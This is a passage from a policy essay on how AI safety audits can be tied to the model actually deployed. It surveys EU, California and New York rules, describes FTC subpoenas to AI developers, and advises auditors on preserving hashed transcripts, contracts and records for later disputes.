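The focus on training is reasonable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. A company can also suffer a serious failure with a model it never releases. But a team that already spends months inside a company could add occasional hash checks with little extra work, which would make its other findings more useful to the public.

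### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now give some force to developers' statements, but none requires a public, checkable link between an evaluation and the deployed model.

| | Naming the evaluated version | Reporting changes | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Documentation identifies the model and its public versions, with evidence of authenticity where available | Companies that signed the code update their risk reports when a change undermines the earlier conclusions | Fines for giving the European Commission incorrect or misleading information |
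| California's SB 53 | A public report accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model, but the law doesn't require a snapshot name or hash | A substantial modification requires a new report | A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | A similar ban, with higher penalties for repeat violations |

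The EU's code comes closest to asking for authentication. Its documentation form gives two examples of suitable evidence: a secure hash for a downloadable model and a web address for one offered as a service. The web address is only weak evidence of which weights the service runs. Developers give the form to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to the model through an API or its source code. This power to demand access resembles a court's power to order discovery, but users and outside auditors can't invoke it.

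The American laws let the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it makes this decision. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law. Abraham and Bucknall find a similar gap in Europe, where official guidance sets a threshold based on computing power that mainly covers further training. A new system prompt or filter needs almost no computing power, so the threshold would miss it.

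Harbor's developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the changes of April 1. But in California, a large developer that violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer promised in its framework to log every change to the weights, system prompt and filters, a missing entry could violate the law. Regulators and customers should press for that promise for this reason.

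The bans on false statements also have limits. California's ban covers statements about catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A misleading claim that Harbor refuses 97 percent of ordinary hacking requests might fall outside the ban, though consumer protection law is broader.

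### When a regulator or court asks for the evidence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, which can include claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas that month. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

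An investigation changes the position of anyone who holds audit evidence, even though it is not a finding that the company broke the law. The agency can demand records that a private auditor could only request, and knowingly lying to it about something important is a federal crime even when the speaker isn't under oath. If the case goes to trial, the company's lawyers will act as the opponent that the audit lacked and attack any record that helps the agency.

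Suppose Harbor's developer advertises the March refusal rate in May. The auditor's certificate of identity could show that the finding lapsed on March 31, and the contract could show that the developer knew this. An auditor should assume that such a dispute is possible and keep the following from the start:

- the raw transcripts, with the request numbers, times, settings and seeds, and a hash published before anyone disputed them
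- the test code, the grader's snapshot and the study of the grader's errors
- every statement the developer signed, with the signer's name and the records behind it
- requests for access that the developer refused, and the report as it stood before redaction
- the contract, including the developer's rights over staffing and publication

When a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can presume that the missing records were unfavorable to that party only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Auditors can't impose that penalty on a developer, but they can report that records are missing and suspend any finding that depends on them.

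Another problem for embedded assessors is that their evidence may be on the developer's equipment. OpenAI, for example, will supply the devices and infrastructure that Transluce uses on site. The auditor may not be able to take confidential records away, but it can publish a hash of them each day to expose any later alteration. A third party could also hold a sealed copy in case the developer loses or deletes the original.

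Confidentiality agreements can require an auditor to return or destroy material when the work ends. The contract should instead let the auditor or the third party keep it for several years and allow the auditor to answer a subpoena. A confidentiality agreement doesn't normally override a subpoena, but a judge can limit who sees trade secrets. At least two people on the audit team should know the test well enough to explain it under oath, because a case may take years to reach trial and the person who ran the test may have left by then.
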